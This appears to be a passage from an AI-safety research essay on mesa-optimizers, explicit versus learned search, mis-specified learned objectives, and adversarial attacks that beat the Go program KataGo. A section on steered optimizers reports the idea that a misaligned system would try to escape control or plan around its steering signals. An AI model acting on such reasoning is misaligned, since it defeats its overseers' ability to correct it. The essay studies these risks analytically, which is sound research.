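Even a complete account of Leela would not test the claim in section 2.2 that explicit search makes learned search less likely. Testing that requires training two networks with the same architecture in similar ways, one with explicit search and one without, and examining both in the same way. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest test of this question is a controlled experiment on Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*. They added a hand-written tactical module to the first step of AlphaZero's tree search to pick out urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent who is about to complete a row. For each game, they trained networks from identical starting weights, with and without the module, then tested all of them with the module switched off.

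When tested without the hand-written module, networks trained with it defended better than networks trained without it. If hand-written help reduced the need to learn a skill, they should have been worse. In the version where the module restricted the search to urgent moves, networks trained with it made correct defensive moves 26.3% of the time in Gomoku, compared with 13.8% for those trained without it. In Go, the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%. A version that only nudged the search towards those moves did about as well. The networks learned from the search's visit counts, which the module had changed.

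The networks learned only a limited amount, though. Switching the module back on raised the rate to nearly 100%, so most of the skill came from the hand-written part. In a separate test, training with the module gave an advantage of 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of position but only 1.3 on new ones, which looks more like learned patterns than calculation. The experiment also doesn't provide the missing comparison, because every network trained with tree search, and Li and colleagues measured responses to immediate threats, not look-ahead.

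Miłosz and colleagues instead took a Leela network that had learned from search and trained it further through self-play without tree search. Its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%. This could mean that training without search strengthens look-ahead, but they measured only performance, and the network had already learned from search. Running the patching and probing tests on the network before and after this extra training would be an easy first step.

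The best-studied example of a network trained without explicit search plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so planning helps. The network is recurrent, has only 1.29 million parameters, and learned through ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find plans inside this type of network, and showed that changing the plans changed its behaviour. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues obtained similar results on harder levels, where a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network also solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. But the team found no sign that it scored competing plans against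 each other, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search.

A later study reached a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds its plans:

1. Certain groups of activations mark the direction in which a box will later move from each square.
2. The network's weights extend these markings step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
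3. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, which lets another path take over.
4. If two paths for a box remain, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and treat the strength of its activations as a learned value function. This value function differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step. The activations do not track path length, and the network tends to choose shorter paths only because they connect to the target sooner. It is debatable whether activation strength amounts to an internal objective, but the network does generate, prune and select paths, which is much more than anyone has demonstrated in Leela.

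Explicit search is only one of several differences between the two cases that could explain the contrast. Sokoban, unlike chess, has no opponent. The Sokoban network can carry a plan from one step to the next, a kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues list among the features favouring mesa-optimizers, while Leela's policy network has to choose each move in a single pass. Leela's network is also more than 80 times larger, so a search mechanism in it would be harder to find.

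Sokoban may still be the best place to run the missing experiment. Explicit search works there, since MuZero plays it about as well as the recurrent network does. Researchers could train copies of the recurrent network with and without a tree search around them, then look for the same path-building mechanism in each. They would need two versions with tree search. In one, the network would learn to imitate the search's visit counts, as in AlphaZero. In the other, it would supply estimates to the search but never have to predict the search's choices. Only the second version would isolate the incentive that section 2.2 describes, because the first also trains the network to copy the search.

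## What happens when the search is written by hand but the objective is learned

If the danger is a search with the wrong objective, it isn't obvious why it matters whether the search is learned or written by hand. Section 2.2 doesn't answer this objection, because it covers only whether mesa-optimizers arise. The reader who raised it in 2019 also asked whether any of the worries apply only to learned search, since a hand-written search can use a learned objective too.

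One reply was that programmers have more control over a separate objective because they can train it directly or force it to take a certain form. This assumes that the learned parts learn as intended and that no further mesa-optimizer arises inside them, so the extra control depends partly on the prediction in section 2.2. A reward predictor is also a network, and if it learned to search, designers would again have an objective they could not locate.

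### What changes when training targets the prediction

Hubinger and colleagues describe ordinary training of a mesa-optimizer with two nested maximizations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters, π_θ is the policy the network arrives at, O_base and O_mesa are the base objective and the mesa-objective, and E is an average. O_mesa affects the score only through the policy.

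For a reward predictor, the score might instead be the squared gap between predicted and actual reward. Suppose a predictor assigns 10 to reaching a door and 0 to everything else, when the true rewards are 1 and 0. A planner would take the same routes either way, so training on behaviour would not correct the mistake, but training on predictions would.

This difference matters more in a toy example that the paper gives for ordinary mesa-optimizers. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that values button presses behaves exactly like one that values light, so selection by behaviour can't separate them, even though the delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. A predictor that expects reward at the moment of the press would be wrong every time, and training would correct it. But a predictor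 with memory could learn to expect reward ten seconds after a press, which would fit the data perfectly without depending on the lamp.

Separate training may weaken another source of pseudo-alignment. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can favour proxies because they save computation at run time. An animal that simply wants food, for example, doesn't have to work out that eating will help it reproduce. A reward predictor scored only on accuracy is under less pressure to save computation. But an explicit search may run its evaluation thousands of times per decision, so designers have their own reason to keep the evaluation quick to compute.

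### A hand-written planner in the red-door maze

The red-door maze illustrates the paper's reservation that a learned model of the base objective is underdetermined off-distribution. In training, every door is red and nothing else is. A predictor that has learned "door" and one that has learned "red" both predict this data perfectly, so the training loss doesn't favor either.

Suppose training produces the "red" predictor, and designers connect it to a flawless path-finding routine. They put the system in a new maze with a blue door 3 steps to the left of the start and red crates 6, 10 and 12 steps to the right. The planner considers every route up to some maximum length and takes the one with the highest total predicted reward. With a limit of 5 steps, it finds nothing red, all routes tie, and it may go through the door by chance. With a limit of 6, it goes to the first crate, and with a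 limit of 12, it collects all three, although their true reward is zero. A longer search makes the system better at reaching the wrong objects, so a test that used only short searches could miss the problem.

Designers could fix this predictor by adding red crates to the training mazes. Keeping the predictor separate also lets them show it a picture of a crate and read its prediction without the agent moving. Both steps require someone to suspect that colour is the problem, which is easy in a maze with two features but much harder in an environment where thousands of features happen to occur together.

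### Steered optimizers

Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, explains why programmers may be unable to avoid learned objectives in a very general system by writing the goal as well as the search. Byrnes's "steered optimizer" has two layers. The inner layer is a hand-coded algorithm that learns a model of the world, plans with it and acts, in one very long run. The base layer monitors the inner layer and steers it, in the simplest case by sending rewards. The inner layer works out what the rewards correlate with, adopts that as its goal and plans to get more of it. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with the neocortex as the inner layer and the subcortex steering.

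It is hard to write the goal into the source code because the system starts without the concepts the goal refers to. Byrnes expects that the easiest way to build the inner layer is to let it form its world-model from scratch, by finding patterns in its input and then patterns in those patterns. If the goal is to maximize paperclips, the new system has no concept of a paperclip. It has to run for a while before it forms one, and its world-model becomes harder for people to understand as it grows.

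Inner alignment in this design means that the inner layer's goals match the formula the base layer uses to compute rewards. One of Byrnes's examples of failure is a person who refuses to try a drug because they foresee that addiction would give them a new goal. If an alien had designed the brain to make people want the drug, the steering mechanism would work as built, but people who understood the mechanism could avoid triggering it. The maze planner can't fail this way because it has no model of its own training.

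A commenter, Pongo, suggested that a misaligned steered optimizer would try to escape control as soon as possible, so it might make a clumsy attempt before it was strong enough to succeed. Byrnes did not want to rely on this, because by the time the system understood the steering signals, it might already be able to plan around them.

Byrnes agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that a system with a hand-written search can still learn the wrong objective, and calls the inner alignment problems of steered optimizers and mesa-optimizers directly analogous. But the approach in Section 3.3 benefits from keeping the reward predictor separate from the planner, whereas Byrnes would merge them, because recognising that rewards track paperclips takes much the same knowledge of the world as making paperclips. If Byrnes is right, the separation that gives designers access to the objective may be hard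 to maintain in very capable systems.

Designers might regain some access to the goal by looking for it after the system has formed its concepts. Byrnes mentions that a person with interpretability tools could edit the inner layer's goals directly. *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes a system with hard-coded search that uses a mathematical definition of agents and goals to identify human values in its learned world-model. Both approaches depend on the system having learned the right concept and on a reliable way to find it.

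### Errors of evaluation in Go

Most of the evidence on learned evaluations under explicit search comes from board games, where the learned part has a different job from the reward predictor's. A planner that looks d steps ahead can score a line of play as

r(s₁) + … + r(s_d) + v(s_d)

where r(s) is the reward on reaching a state and v(s_d) estimates everything that comes after the search stops. In AlphaZero, r comes from the rules and is zero until the game ends, while v is learned. A mistake in v is an error of evaluation. If the search reaches the end of the game, the real result replaces v, so more search should help. In a system with a reward predictor, r itself is learned and stays in the sum however far the search goes. A mistake there gives the search a wrong objective.

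KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through AlphaZero-style self-play and has the first kind of weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. It also used tree search, but took KataGo's moves in the tree from KataGo's own network. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained each adversary against early versions of KataGo first, then against stronger versions, and then against KataGo with more search, moving on as the adversary improved.

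Their first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A hand-written rule against premature passing stopped this completely. The researchers then repeated the attack and got an adversary that lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures it. Amateurs can beat this adversary, yet it won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, enough to play far better than any human. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

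KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions of this type. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a later version of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. New ring-capturing adversaries beat all three defences.

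| Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no training against the attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Same | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Same | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
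| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries, and some are based on only 40 or 50 games, so they don't rank the defences precisely. Within each program, though, more search lowers the adversary's win rate, as expected if the fault is in v, but only slowly. KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

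The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. What KataGo learned from one version of the ring did not carry over well to others, although people find the versions about equally easy to handle. Another adversary, which used no ring, got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's network receives the moves that rule forbids as an input.

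The KataGo results show that a learned evaluation can be excellent in ordinary play and badly wrong in positions that a beginner would understand. They don't show that KataGo is optimizing for anything other than winning. Similar blind spots in a reward predictor would be worse, because no final score would correct them. They might also cause failures without an adversary. If a predictor rates 999 plans correctly and wildly overrates one, a thorough search for the highest rating will choose that one.

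### Good play with bad value estimates

Researchers can measure evaluation errors directly in games small enough to solve. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, they checked every legal position. AlphaZero played optimally, but its value estimates were sometimes confidently wrong, mostly in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, its policy output picked the winning move while its value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training loss has a separate term for each output and no term that makes them agree. Sandmann and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the value estimates usually favoured the right move and the policy did not.

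For the two larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play the moves it considered worst, which took it into neglected parts of the game. They kept only endgame positions with large value errors, over 10,000 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and over 50,000 in Connect Four. The average squared errors were 2.63 and 2.36, respectively, where 4 would mean complete confidence in the wrong winner. Because of this selection, we can infer little from the averages about how common such errors are.

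They then had AlphaZero sometimes choose moves by its value estimates alone during training, and added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions on which those estimates were inconsistent. This cut the average value error on the collected positions by 55% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 45% in Connect Four. These were small networks with at most 50 simulations per move, so KataGo is better evidence about strong programs. Kong, Ram and Yu's *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* also found strong but imperfect play in Connect Four and in Chomp, another game with known solutions.

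Grupen and colleagues conclude that search masks these faults. Designers who want to benefit from a separate objective therefore can't judge it by the whole system's performance. They have to test the learned component on its own, but outside solved games they rarely have a complete set of correct answers to test it against.

### Does tree search pursue the reward itself?

A related dispute is whether AlphaZero's search is aimed at winning or at whatever its network has learned to value. Turner (2024) argued in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that reward in modern reinforcement learning is a tool for updating parameters and does not by itself create systems that seek reward. Turner's earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target* made a similar case. According to a note added in 2023, that essay addresses methods that learn a policy without a model to plan with.

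A commenter objected that AlphaZero is an exception. As the search tree grows, it approaches the complete game tree, where each line of play gets its score from the game's real result and the network's mistakes no longer matter. The commenter regarded the network as a cache that reduces the computation this search needs. When ahead, programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, as one would expect from a search that counts wins and ignores the margin.

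Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's optimization does not come from search on the reward signal. The program learns an evaluation and then searches with it, so the whole system may pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. Turner agreed that a system would target reward if its optimization came mainly from searching over reward directly.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the system's choices depend in practice on searching over real results. KataGo provides some evidence for each side. It does better against the adversary with more search, which fits the commenter's argument. But Go's complete game tree is far too large to search, and even at ten million visits a mistaken evaluation could still decide the game.

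The commenter's argument also requires a true reward for the search to find. If the reward is a learned prediction, a longer search converges on whatever the predictor rates highest, which in the maze is the crates. Another participant in the discussion also thought that tree search maximizes reward, but expected AI systems to develop in that direction and thought that most of the danger lay there.
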